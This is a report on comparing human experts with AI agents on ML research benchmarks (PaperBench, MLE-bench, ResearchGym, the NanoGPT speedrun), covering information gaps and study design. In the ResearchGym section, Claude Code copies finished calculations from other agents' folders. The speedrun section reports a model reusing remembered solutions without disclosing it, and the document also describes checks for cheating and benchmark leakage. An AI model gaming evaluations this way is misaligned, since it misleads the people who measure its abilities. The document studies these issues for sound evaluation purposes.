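PaperBench participants have to replicate the main experiments of a machine learning paper and write all the code from scratch. The 20 papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. A rubric for each paper breaks the work into small requirements, with 8,316 across all 20. An AI judge decides which requirements a submission meets, and the score is the weighted share of requirements met.

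Each paper comes with an addendum, a file of clarifications from an original author. Two research engineers drafted the rubric, and after an internal review the paper's author checked it, often over several rounds. The engineers added the author's clarifications of ambiguous methods or results to the addendum, which also lists the parts of the paper participants can ignore. Writing the rubric and addendum for one paper took many tens of hours.

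The paper's author therefore supplied the answers, but engineers writing a marking scheme presumably asked many of the questions. Someone whose training run had just failed might have asked different ones.

People and agents received the same addendum. Neither saw the rubric or the second file of reference information that the AI judge sometimes had for grading. People's instructions were as close as possible to the agents', with extra notes on what the job involved and how to set up their machine. Both groups could use the web, except for the original authors' code and other listed sites. People could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Starace and colleagues don't mention any way for people to ask further questions during an attempt.

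### A human lead in April 2025

The human baseline in PaperBench came from eight people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning. Together they made three attempts at each of four papers, with each person assigned to the papers they felt most confident about replicating. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to three more weeks of part-time work.

One of these attempts ended after 24 hours of work. On the other three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The model led at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. Across all 20 papers, o1 averaged 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21.0%, each using the better of the two scaffolds tested with a 12-hour limit.

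The people and o1 both had the addendum, so it could explain the human lead of about 15 points only if people made better use of it. The lead probably comes more from comparing the best human attempt with an average of o1's repeated runs. Familiarity with their chosen papers and access to AI assistants may also have helped people.

The human baseline is hard to apply to newer models. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) ran PaperBench with Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5 and used GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex as a reference. Its averages cover all 20 papers, so they can't be compared with the human score, which covers only three. Newer models may also have seen the original authors' code in training, since nearly all of it is online. Starace and colleagues thought this probably had not affected models from early 2025 but warned that it could inflate the scores of later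 models.

### What asking is worth to an agent

Neither benchmark measures how an agent would do without the missing details and with no one to ask. Other researchers have tested this, including Li and colleagues in an experiment with software commissions. They gave models three versions of a task: the full description, a version with details removed, and the same reduced version with a user to question.

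*Ambig-SWE* applied it to 500 real software issues. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a vague summary, and another copy of GPT-4o played the person who had reported the issue. To measure how much answers helped a model that did ask, the researchers required the models to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full issue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

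In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let the model decide whether to ask questions. They deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, and a simulated user answered only questions about the deleted information. The table gives results on 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of how well models use software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

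| Model | Full description | Details removed | Details removed, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

These four models recovered between 43% and 67% of the loss by asking questions. Pu and colleagues chose half of the reduced tasks because agents had failed every trial without the missing detail, so the loss is larger than a typical vague request would cause. The two perfect scores in the first column also result from task selection, since the researchers kept only tasks that these models could already solve.

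### Failing to ask and failing to use the answer

An agent can score lower than it would with the full description because it doesn't ask questions, asks bad ones or misuses good answers. On software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, Pu and colleagues found large differences in how often agents asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and the option to ask raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

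Instructions can change this behaviour, though not reliably. When *Ambig-SWE* made questions optional, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to ask about 81% of the vague issues under a neutral instruction and about 9% under a more encouraging one. But it also began asking about 24% of the complete issues, up from none. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under any of the three instructions.

GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every attempt on MCP-Atlas but recovered only 32 of the 58 points it had lost, which shows that asking is not enough. In 97% of the attempts where it asked questions, an AI judge found faults in their wording, most often because GPT-5.2 had packed several questions into one. The judge thought that GPT-5.2 had misread the reply in 30% of these attempts and had failed to use the information in its solution in 15%. These are one model's opinions of another's conversations, but they suggest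 that poorly worded questions were more common than misread or unused replies.

Qwen 3 Coder more clearly failed to use the answers it received. When the researchers forced it to request information, it was sometimes told which files needed changing but searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of the issues on which it had this information and 55% of the others.

Agents are especially unlikely to ask about a rule they have never heard of. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four scaffolds on 48 tasks whose goal, context or constraints had been made unclear. An unclear goal cut the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2 points, but they cut the share of runs that met the constraints by 73 points.

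Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the same system's average under the full description. This estimate is generous because it assumes that a single question recovers all the missing information. Most of the constraint violations still remained, which means that in most of the runs that violated a constraint, the agent cannot have asked a question.

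### When each kind of answer is fairer

The strongest argument for written answers is that a document can mention a rule nobody would have thought to ask about, while a live user who waits for questions may never reveal it. Other researchers can also inspect written answers. Everyone gets the same words, so a difference in PaperBench scores can't arise because one participant asked the paper's author a better question.

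Answers written in advance depend on someone anticipating the questions. If PaperBench's engineers missed an ambiguity, every participant had to guess, and experienced researchers and models may not guess equally well. Part of an applied scientist's job is also to find out what a customer wants. A benchmark that supplied the whole specification would remove that part of the job, and the gap between 83% and 65% would disappear.

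Live answers preserve that skill, but what participants learn depends on how they ask and how welcome they feel. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first condition and 124 in the second, and its gain in partial credit fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. Human baseliners may react the same way to a staff member who seems impatient.

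Live answers can also turn into hints. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* knew which files needed changing, which even the full issue description did not spell out. A programmer can work this out from the code, but an agent could learn it by asking the right question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obtained these file locations for 9% of the issues, and it solved 60% of those issues and 38% of the rest. The two groups of issues may have differed in difficulty, and the gap was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4 (67% against 61%).

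Written answers are usually better for comparing research skill, because every participant gets the same information. Live answers suit a test of whether an agent could replace a contractor, but participants who question the same user may end up with quite different information, so the study has to record what each one asked and learned, as AppSci-Bench does.

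## MLE-bench, ResearchGym and the NanoGPT speedrun: human results made for another purpose

AppSci-Bench's human figures come from only two people per task, and paying more experts soon becomes expensive. Researchers can avoid that cost by using results that people already produced for their own reasons, such as competition entries, published papers and records in a public contest. These people often had stronger motives to do well than experts paid to provide a baseline. But no researcher controlled what they knew or how long they worked, and many of them published solutions that AI models may since have been trained on.

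### How MLE-bench awards medals

Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions. Organisers publish a dataset and a scoring rule, teams submit predictions, and Kaggle ranks the teams. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turns 75 finished competitions into a benchmark for AI agents. An agent receives a competition's description and data, trains a model and submits a file of predictions. A program then scores the file and calculates where it would have placed among the original teams.

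Kaggle gives medals to the top teams, and MLE-bench copies its thresholds:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 14 win gold and the top 200 win at least bronze. With 50 teams, the top five win gold. Chan and colleagues say the thresholds should make medals roughly comparable across competitions, but small competitions can distort the totals. In the *MLE-World* (2026) experiments, more than half of all golds came from one task with a small leaderboard, and 12 of the 17 tasks produced none. *MLE-World* therefore ranks agents mainly by the percentage of human entries they beat.

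MLE-bench's main metric is the share of attempts that earn any medal. A perfect score would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people had each won medals in 75 competitions when Chan and colleagues checked.

### What the entrants had

| | Kaggle entrants | Agents in the 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Often weeks or months | 24 hours |
| Feedback | Often up to five scored submissions a day | Unlimited checks of the file's validity, with no score |
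| Other people | Teammates, discussion forums and shared code | None, and a ban on viewing solutions |
| Hardware | Their own, or a free 16 GB GPU from Kaggle | One 24 GB GPU |
| Methods | Those known at the time | Anything the model had learned since |

An agent has less need of the forums for clarifying questions because two or more engineers screened every competition and kept only those with descriptions clear enough to work from without the discussion pages. But entrants also used the forums to trade ideas and code, which are hints in the strict sense, and an agent working alone gets none of these.

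The live leaderboard gave entrants a lot of feedback. A team that used all five daily submissions for 90 days would have seen 450 scores. This feedback could also mislead them, and some teams tuned their models too closely to the public ranking. Chan and colleagues therefore compare agents with the private ranking, which Kaggle calculates on separate data.

Time seems to explain only part of the gap between the early agents and human medallists. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions when given 24 hours and 11.8% when given 100 hours. Many agents of that period stopped early or failed to submit a valid file, so they would probably have gained little from having three months.

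The agents' main advantage is knowledge of methods developed after the competitions ended. A model tested in 2024 could draw on about five more years of methods than an entrant in a 2019 competition. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this may make older competitions easier. They estimate that an experienced engineer today could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the 75 competitions in under two hours, excluding model training time.

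MLE-bench also warns that its agents and the Kaggle entrants have different data. Kaggle often keeps its test data secret, so for many competitions MLE-bench sets aside part of the public training data, usually 10%, as a new test set. This leaves the agent with less data to learn from than the entrants had. Sample submissions and gold-medal submissions scored about as expected on the new tests, which suggests that the human rankings still apply reasonably well, at least on average.

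### From 17% to 76%

In 2024, the best agent, which ran OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of competitions. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% with 24 hours and 76.0% with 48, the highest rate on the full benchmark. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two differ by only four medals (53 and 57), so chance could explain much of the difference between them, but not the rise since 2024.

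The newer agents also have different information from the Kaggle entrants. Pro² Agent searches the web and the academic literature for suitable methods, and the time this takes counts toward its time limit. Kaggle entrants could search too, but they couldn't read papers written after their competitions ended.

Experience can change an agent's score as much as it might a person's. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes a system that won medals in 9 of the 22 easiest competitions on a first pass, and in 17 after it had accumulated skills over several phases of work. The higher figure is not necessarily unfair, since a Kaggle veteran also brings lessons from earlier contests, but unlike the first-pass result, it is the score of an experienced agent.

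In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), the developers could see their system's test grades between rounds of work, and these grades influenced what they built next, whereas Kaggle teams learned their private scores only at the end. Like the official MLE-bench leaderboard, Chen and colleagues exclude submissions that used feedback from the test set. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) hid all test scores from the agents they compared.

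### Whether the agents already knew the answers

Winners often explain their methods on Kaggle's forums, and many entrants publish their code. A model trained on these pages may have learned how to win a competition before it opens the data. The new test sets add another risk because their answers come from the original training data, which anyone could download during the contest.

Chan and colleagues forbade agents to look up solutions or write predictions from memory. They used a language model to check the logs of medal-winning runs for signs of cheating, and a plagiarism detector to compare the agents' code with up to 50 leading public solutions per competition. Neither check found a confirmed violation.

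Code can differ while the underlying strategy is the same, so MLE-bench also reports two tests for subtler effects. The first measured how predictable each competition's page and its most popular discussion posts were to GPT-4o's base model, on the theory that text a model has seen before is more predictable to it. This measure of familiarity did not correlate with GPT-4o's performance. The second test used rewritten descriptions of all 75 competitions that made them hard to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of competitions with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

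This is good evidence that GPT-4o was not simply reciting solutions. It is weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because the reported errors are consistent with a loss of about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the model's score. The model could also still use a general strategy learned from past winners after the description was rewritten.

The clean result for GPT-4o is a poor guide to models two years newer, as Chan and colleagues warned. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark test sets have entered the training data of base models. In one of its examples, from a music task, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed four vocal ranges that a hidden test checked and that the instructions never mentioned. These findings do not show that anyone's MLE-bench score is inflated.

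### ResearchGym: a paper without its main idea

A published paper is a harder standard than a medal, because it contains a method that was new at the time. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, built five tasks from papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code and kept the data, the scoring programs and the older methods used as baselines. The agent also gets a description of the goal and a table of existing results with a blank row for its own.

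ResearchGym treats the original paper's result as a "soft upper bound", since an agent might find something better. It checks that the tasks are sound by putting the missing method back and reproducing the published scores, with small deviations.

The human researchers had many advantages over the agents. A conference paper usually takes months, which gives people time to learn which ideas fail and change their approach. For a paper about splitting materials-science text into units that a model can process, the researchers collected thousands of documents and built a new dataset. The agents always tried to solve the same problem with hand-written text patterns.

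Conferences also select for success. A team that spends six months on an idea that doesn't work usually has no paper to submit, so the comparison leaves out its failure but counts all of an agent's failures.

The main agent ran GPT-5 with a limit of 12 hours and $10 of model use, and made three attempts at each task. Only one of the 15 attempts beat the best older method, and on average the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, its best attempt reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the best older method and 88.0% for the authors' own method.

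The one success, which was only partial, came on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series. The agent scored 0.589 on one of two measures, well above the authors' 0.463. On the other, its best result was 0.525, below both the authors' 0.602 and the older method's 0.573. The agent discovered a different method from the authors'.

### How much the authors' idea was worth

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested whether the agent failed because it lacked the original authors' insight. They gave it a short description of the missing method's central idea, without code or settings. Its average score rose from 39% of the original authors' score in ordinary attempts to 53%, but no reported result beat the older methods. On a reinforcement learning task, the agent described the idea correctly, but its data generator never produced data, and it ended with about 2% of the original authors'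 score.

The hinted average comes from few runs, so the 14-point gain may be partly luck. The experiment still suggests that GPT-5's main difficulty was making an idea work. The hint left out the practical details that people learn by building a method, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of everything the authors knew. Giving the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and $10 didn't help, so lack of time was probably not the main problem, at least at that scale.

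The files could also act as hints. On the task about forgetting, the researchers kept some code for LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model with less compute, because one of the older methods needed it. They worried that it might steer agents towards similar ideas. In more than 20 runs, every agent proposed a variation on LoRA. The authors' own method was also a form of LoRA, so the leftover code pointed agents towards a useful approach, although it may have discouraged them from trying others.

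### Keeping the papers away from the agents

ResearchGym's designers wanted papers that GPT-5 could not have seen in its training, which ended on 30 September 2024. Early drafts of two of the five papers appeared just after that, in October. The agents could search the web as a human researcher would, but with a date limit and a ban on 160 addresses where the papers or their code appeared. The ResearchGym paper gives the date limit as October 2024 in one place and the end of December in another. If the later date is correct, only the ban would have kept the two drafts out of the search results.

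Another AI agent then inspected the logs and files for cheating. Manual review confirmed every run the agent flagged, though the agent may have missed others. In an early trial, Claude Code found folders left behind by previous agents and copied their finished calculations. The researchers fixed this before the final runs by isolating each agent's files.

These precautions work for GPT-5 but not for newer models. All five papers were public by the training cutoffs METR gives for GPT-5.5 (December 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026). If one of these models matched the authors' results, it would be hard to tell whether it had rediscovered the method or remembered it. TasteVal's designers avoid this problem by keeping their tasks secret, but a benchmark made from published papers can only replace old papers with new ones.

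### Pricing human progress on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Everyone uses eight H100 GPUs and must reach the same prediction error on a sample of web text. Each contributor builds on the current record's code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

In July 2026, METR compared agents with these contributors by cost. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which people become better value than an agent. If $s_A(x)$ is the agent's improvement after spending $x$ dollars and $s_H(x)$ is the improvement people would achieve for the same money, a companion note from METR defines the horizon as

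$$x^* = \sup\{x \geq 0 : s_A(x) \geq s_H(x)\}$$

This requires an estimate of how many hours humans need for a given amount of progress, but nobody had tracked the contributors' hours. METR therefore interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours of work behind every record from its code and discussion. This came to 10 hours per 1%. For the six records covered in the interviews, however, contributors had reported 1.58 times as many hours as the model estimated, so METR scaled the figure up to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

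This figure is very rough. The 95% interval for the scaling factor alone runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the cost between about $1,600 and $3,900. The estimate also leaves out a lot of time spent thinking. One contributor, with 18 records, spent about 500 further hours over the year considering ideas and talking to others. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 that METR counted for the six records in the interviews.

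Familiarity also affected how long a record took. The same contributor spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process, and about 10 minutes on the latest, which was unusually quick. Neither contributor thought experience had made records easier to set overall, because good ideas were also becoming harder to find.

### What the agents knew about earlier records

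METR started its agents from the code of record 78, set in March 2026. The agents could study the improvements that had survived in that code, but METR describes no further briefing on earlier records. The contributors also knew much of what had failed, since they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

With up to $10,000 spent per run, Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, respectively. If 1% of human progress cost $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The cost estimate for human progress also excludes GPU time, which made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. Including it would lengthen the agents' horizons.

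METR had first tried starting from record 12, set in November 2024. That gave the agents the advantage, because later records had been public for long enough to enter their training data. Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and named a technique from record 14. GPT-5.5's output contained no mention of remembering anything, but its changes closely resembled those in records 18, 22 and 24. METR did not use these runs as evidence of ability.

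Record 78 was set after the training cutoff of every model tested except Opus 4.8. METR asked all the models about later records, and none showed any knowledge of them. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because GPT-5.5's earlier run suggests that a model can use an idea without saying where it came from. METR also cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models on the speedrun itself.

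Starting from a later record may make models look weaker than they would on code that only people had improved. AI had already produced some of the improvements in record 78, including record 72, so earlier agents may have taken the gains that agents find most easily. An earlier start, however, lets models use remembered answers.

The speedrun also gives a rough idea of how much effort a ready-made solution saves. By the AI judge's estimates, contributors needed about eight times as many hours per 1% improvement for an original idea as for one imported from elsewhere. Before record 19, when most contributors were importing known techniques, each 1% cost only about $200. An agent that remembers the later records saves effort in the same way, and it doesn't have to find the technique or recognise that it applies.

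### Results achieved and skill under equal conditions

Comparisons with existing results help show what an agent can deliver. *Pro² Agent*'s scores suggest that, for a company with a well-defined prediction problem and clean data, an agent could often take a day or two to produce a model that would once have earned a medal. It doesn't matter to the company if the agent scored well by using newer methods than the original entrants had, but it does matter if the agent remembered the winning solution, because the company's own problem has no published winner.

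Even when an agent has never seen a solution to the particular task, medal rates don't give a fair comparison of skill. The agent benefits from methods developed after the competition, while the human entrants benefited from extra months, teammates and scored submissions. Nobody knows how large these advantages are, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The current medal rates could overstate or understate how agents would do against the same people with equal time and knowledge.

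GPT-5's 14 failures in ResearchGym show that it could not do the work reliably in 12 hours, even though its files already included a method to beat. They don't show that it was less skilled than the human authors, because the differences in conditions mostly favoured the authors. Its partial success tells us more about its skill, because it found a new method in far less time than they had, and there was no sign that it had seen the paper.

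In RE-Bench, METR could at least decide how long its recruited experts would work and what instructions they would read. When the human results already exist, an evaluator can't give a Kaggle team from 2019 a 24-hour limit, or find out what the researchers behind a paper would have achieved if they had stopped after the first day.

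## How the studies differ and how to test and report an information gap

The researchers arranged for people to do the tasks in the first six comparisons in this table and used existing human results in the last three.

| Study | Written instructions | Hints | Answers to questions | Prior familiarity | Outside resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Same for both | Agents may have had a folder of papers | Not reported | METR matched people to tasks by specialty | Both had the web; people also had AI chatbots |
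| METR's timed tasks (HCAST) | Same for both | Not reported | Not reported | People knew the field but not the task | Same tools for both; limits on people's use of AI |
| METR's internal issues | Same, apart from one variant | Not reported | Not reported | Maintainers knew the code; contractors and agents did not | Not reported |
| TasteVal | Same for both | Forbidden for both | Both could ask about progress | People had related experience and 4 to 16 paid hours of reading | Both had the web; people could not use AI to plan experiments |
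| AppSci-Bench | Same incomplete request | A scan found no leaks | Both could question the same simulated user | People had not written the tasks | People had a coding assistant running Opus 4.8 |
| PaperBench | Nearly the same | Neither saw the rubric | Both had the same written clarifications | People got papers they felt confident about | Both had the web, minus blocked sites; people also had AI assistants |
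| MLE-bench (2024 agents) | Same description, partly different data | Entrants shared ideas and code; agents could not view solutions | Entrants had forums; agents had nobody to ask | Agents knew later methods | Entrants had teammates and daily scores |
| ResearchGym | Authors chose their problem; agents got a description | Agents got the main idea in a separate test | Not reported | Authors usually had months with the problem | Agents had a filtered web |
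| NanoGPT speedrun | Same goal, different starting code | Both could read the current record's code | Contributors talked to others; agents not reported | Contributors knew what had failed; agents may have known old records | Not reported |

The entries for METR's studies come from Kwa and colleagues, METR's web pages and Parikh's interview with The Cognitive Revolution. In those rows, "not reported" means that none of these sources states the detail clearly.

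### Common and rare kinds of parity

Studies routinely give people and agents equivalent written instructions. In the first six comparisons, both groups read the same or nearly the same text, which takes researchers almost no effort to arrange.

Parity in answers takes more planning. TasteVal, AppSci-Bench and PaperBench each set rules in advance for how participants could get answers and gave both sides the same source.

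No study equalised prior familiarity, and probably none could. People could use AI assistance in RE-Bench, AppSci-Bench and PaperBench, but not to plan experiments in TasteVal.

Most of the differences that researchers created favour people, including the choice of suitable tasks, the paid reading and the AI assistants. The agents' advantages come mainly from training, and researchers can't list everything a model has learned. The table therefore shows more advantages for people, but that doesn't mean their overall advantage was larger.

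### Which effects researchers have measured

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change only the information in the task. Models did much better with answers from a client in Li and colleagues' experiment, and somewhat better with a description of the main idea in ResearchGym. They did worse without the scoring method in TasteVal, though four tasks were too few to rule out chance. Disguising the competitions in MLE-bench made no detectable difference to GPT-4o's performance.

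Those experiments all tested models. The only experiment on people, which Becker describes, varied their access to AI tools but included no agents working alone. None of the nine comparisons in the table varied the information for both people and agents on the same tasks.

Comparisons between different people are weaker evidence, because the people may differ in other ways. The best known example is METR's finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which is based on only four pairs of times. AppSci-Bench shows how such comparisons can mislead, although its data are about models. Srivastava and colleagues found that builds scored higher when the model had learned more of the requirements (a correlation of 0.34 within tasks). Among models of similar ability, however, the correlations were −0.12, −0.15 and 0.29. The overall pattern arose mostly because stronger models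 were better at both asking and building.

Several other effects are plausible, but nobody has measured how much any of them changed a human–agent gap. Chatbots probably raised the human scores in RE-Bench, paid reading probably helped TasteVal's experts, and later models may have trained on published tasks.

### Testing both sides with and without the information

To isolate the effect of the extra information, researchers need to test people and agents both with and without it. All four groups attempt the same tasks with the same budget and scoring. Researchers choose at random which people get the information, since they might otherwise give it to whoever seems to need it most.

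Suppose the extra information is a short guide to an unfamiliar codebase, and the four groups get these invented average scores:

| | Without the guide | With the guide | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Agent | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Agent minus people | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.06 |

The guide helps both sides, but it helps people more. Write $S_H$ and $S_A$ for the human and agent scores, with 1 for the guide and 0 for no guide. The difference between the benefits is

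$$[S_A(1) - S_A(0)] - [S_H(1) - S_H(0)] = 0.18 - 0.24 = -0.06$$

This is also the change in the human–agent gap, which widens from 0.18 to 0.24 when everyone has the guide. A study that gave the guide only to people would report a gap of 0.42, and one that gave it only to the agent would report a tie at 0.48. For the same people and model, the measured gap therefore depends heavily on who received a few pages of notes.

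Whether the gap grows or shrinks can also depend on the scale. The gap grows in points because people gain more points from the guide than the agent does. It shrinks in proportion because the agent's score rises by 60% and theirs by 50%, which takes the agent from 63% of the human score to 67%. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. Ratios suit working time or compute, but points are easier to defend for a score whose zero is arbitrary, as in RE-Bench.

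Some existing studies have part of this design. TasteVal's test without scoring information includes both agent groups and the informed people, but no experts who worked without the information. Three new experts on each of the four tasks would cost about $109,000, based on the average cost per human attempt that Jaffe and Sherburn report.

### Small samples, repeat attempts and uneven expertise

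Small groups make the benefit to people hard to estimate. Suppose people's scores on a task have a standard deviation of 0.20. With $n$ people in each group, the standard error of the estimated benefit is $0.20\sqrt{2/n}$. With three people per group, the 95% interval extends about 0.32 on either side of the estimate, so a true benefit of 0.24 could easily appear to be zero. With 24 per group, it extends about 0.11 on either side, which is narrow enough to show that the guide helps.

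The difference between the benefits is much harder to measure. Even if unlimited runs made the agent's scores exact, an interval of ±0.06 would require about 85 people per group, and the study would still miss a true difference of 0.06 about half the time. For an eight-hour task at $119 an hour, the salary rate Jaffe and Sherburn use, the 170 attempts by both groups would cost about $162,000, compared with about $46,000 for 24 people per group. Most studies should therefore aim to measure the benefit to each side and treat the difference as a rough estimate.

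Srivastava and colleagues had this problem in a different kind of four-group comparison. They tested whether a self-testing stage helped models more in their developers' own coding tools than in the researchers' scaffold. Each model made 84 builds. The difference in benefit was 12.3 points for Opus 5 and −10.3 for GPT-5.5, each uncertain by 10 to 12 points either way, and neither was statistically significant after a correction for testing several models.

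Recruiting more people can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. A guide might help a lot on one codebase and not at all on another. In TasteVal, models' compute multipliers often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude, so the choice of tasks accounted for most of the uncertainty.

Having each person attempt the same task with and without the guide can provide more data, but the first attempt teaches people about the problem, and they can't forget the guide once they have read it. If everyone works without the guide first and practice alone adds 0.10, the guide's apparent benefit rises from 0.24 to 0.34. A better plan uses two tasks, with half the people doing task A with its guide and task B without one, and the other half doing the reverse. Varying the order of the tasks spreads the effect of practice evenly, provided that neither guide helps with the other task.

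Repeat attempts also add less information than new people do. If scores from the same person's attempts have a correlation of 0.5, then 12 attempts by three people give about as much information as single attempts by five people. Similarly, more runs of one model improve the estimate for that model but provide little information about other models.

Uneven expertise can even reverse the result. Suppose the guide adds 0.10 for specialists, who could have worked out most of it, and 0.38 for everyone else. If half the people are specialists, the average benefit is 0.24. If four-fifths are specialists, it falls to about 0.16, less than the agent's 0.18, so the guide appears to help the agent more even though only the recruitment has changed. Researchers can limit this problem by grouping people by expertise and then assigning them at random within each group. They also need to report the mix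 of expertise, because the average benefit depends on it.

### Running a baseline

Few studies can afford four full groups. A careful procedure can still prevent accidental differences and show readers the ones that remain.

1. Pilot the instructions with two or three outsiders per task, and leave their scores out of the baseline. Staff may understand an unclear sentence only because they know what its author meant. Jaffe and Sherburn also reviewed trial runs by agents before a person tried each task, which is useful because agents may misread different sentences. At $119 an hour, each eight-hour pilot costs about $950 and uses up a potential baseliner.

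2. Freeze one set of documents for both sides and give it a version number. Notes that only people need, such as PaperBench's advice on setting up a machine, can go in a separate file that the researchers also publish. Freezing costs little until someone finds a mistake. Researchers must then repeat the earlier attempts or report each version separately. Repeating an agent's run may cost only a few hundred dollars, but repeating a human attempt requires a new person.

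3. Log every question and answer, including those in calls and chat messages, and label each answer as clarification, technical help or a hint. A staff member on call for a single attempt could double its labour cost, though one person can cover several attempts at once. A model is far cheaper. TasteVal's Liaison cost $0.22 per answer, or about $6 for a typical human attempt. But someone has to check a model's answers for errors and leaks.

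4. Pass each clarification to both sides. If the agents run last and receive all the collected answers, they will know more than any one person did. Researchers can avoid this by working in batches and adding new clarifications to everyone's documents between them. A person who is stuck needs an answer immediately, so the log should also record who had which answer and when. Batches delay the study and leave fewer attempts under each version of the documents.

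5. Record familiarity before the attempt, because people who have just succeeded or failed may misjudge what they knew at the start. A 15-minute questionnaire costs about $30 per person. It can ask how often someone has used the method, whether they know the codebase and whether they have seen a published solution. The wording needs care, since asking RE-Bench participants about shuffled embedding tables would have given away the Fix Embedding puzzle. For a model, researchers can record the training cutoff and ask what it knows about the task, as METR did for the NanoGPT speedrun, though the answer may be incomplete.

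6. Report results by familiarity, with the number of people at each level. This costs little money, but it divides a small sample into even smaller groups. It can also expose individuals. Starace and colleagues thank all eight of PaperBench's baseliners by name, so a detailed breakdown might reveal who scored what. Broad categories reduce that risk, and researchers can agree on them with participants beforehand.

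A study with a small budget should start with the version number, the log and the questionnaire, because they cost the least and nobody can reconstruct the information afterwards, as the lack of recordings from RE-Bench shows.

### When equal conditions distort the work

The main objection to this procedure is that strict equality can make the work unrealistic for both sides. Engineers normally ask colleagues for help and use AI tools. Companies can give an agent internal documents and connect it to software that a person would find awkward to use. If researchers remove everything that people and agents can't use in the same way, they may end up measuring how well each copes with odd restrictions.

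In TasteVal, a mild example, people and models had to work through the same Coder, which changed how at least one model worked. When Opus 4.8 could write and run its own code, it did about three times as many training runs, scored its work about half as often and cost about half as much, though its compute multiplier hardly changed.

The objection is strongest when an employer is deciding whether to give a job to a person or an AI agent, and weaker when the question is about skill. Researchers who want to answer both questions can run the equal condition on every task and a realistic condition, with each side's usual resources, on a few. Relaying every clarification has a similar drawback when asking questions is part of the job.

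### What published standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a developer should report about a human baseline. Its authors wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts, and they expect that it would be fairly easy to extend to AI self-improvement. It has three criteria for studies with a human baseline:

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
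| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and important differences from the AI test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated people, how long people took, and anything else that may have affected the results |

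A developer that reports no human baseline has to explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. *STREAM* also includes sample text to show how much detail to report. In one invented example, participants have eight hours, a limit based on a pilot with three other experts. They can use the web but not AI assistants, and one person gets an extra hour after a technical fault.

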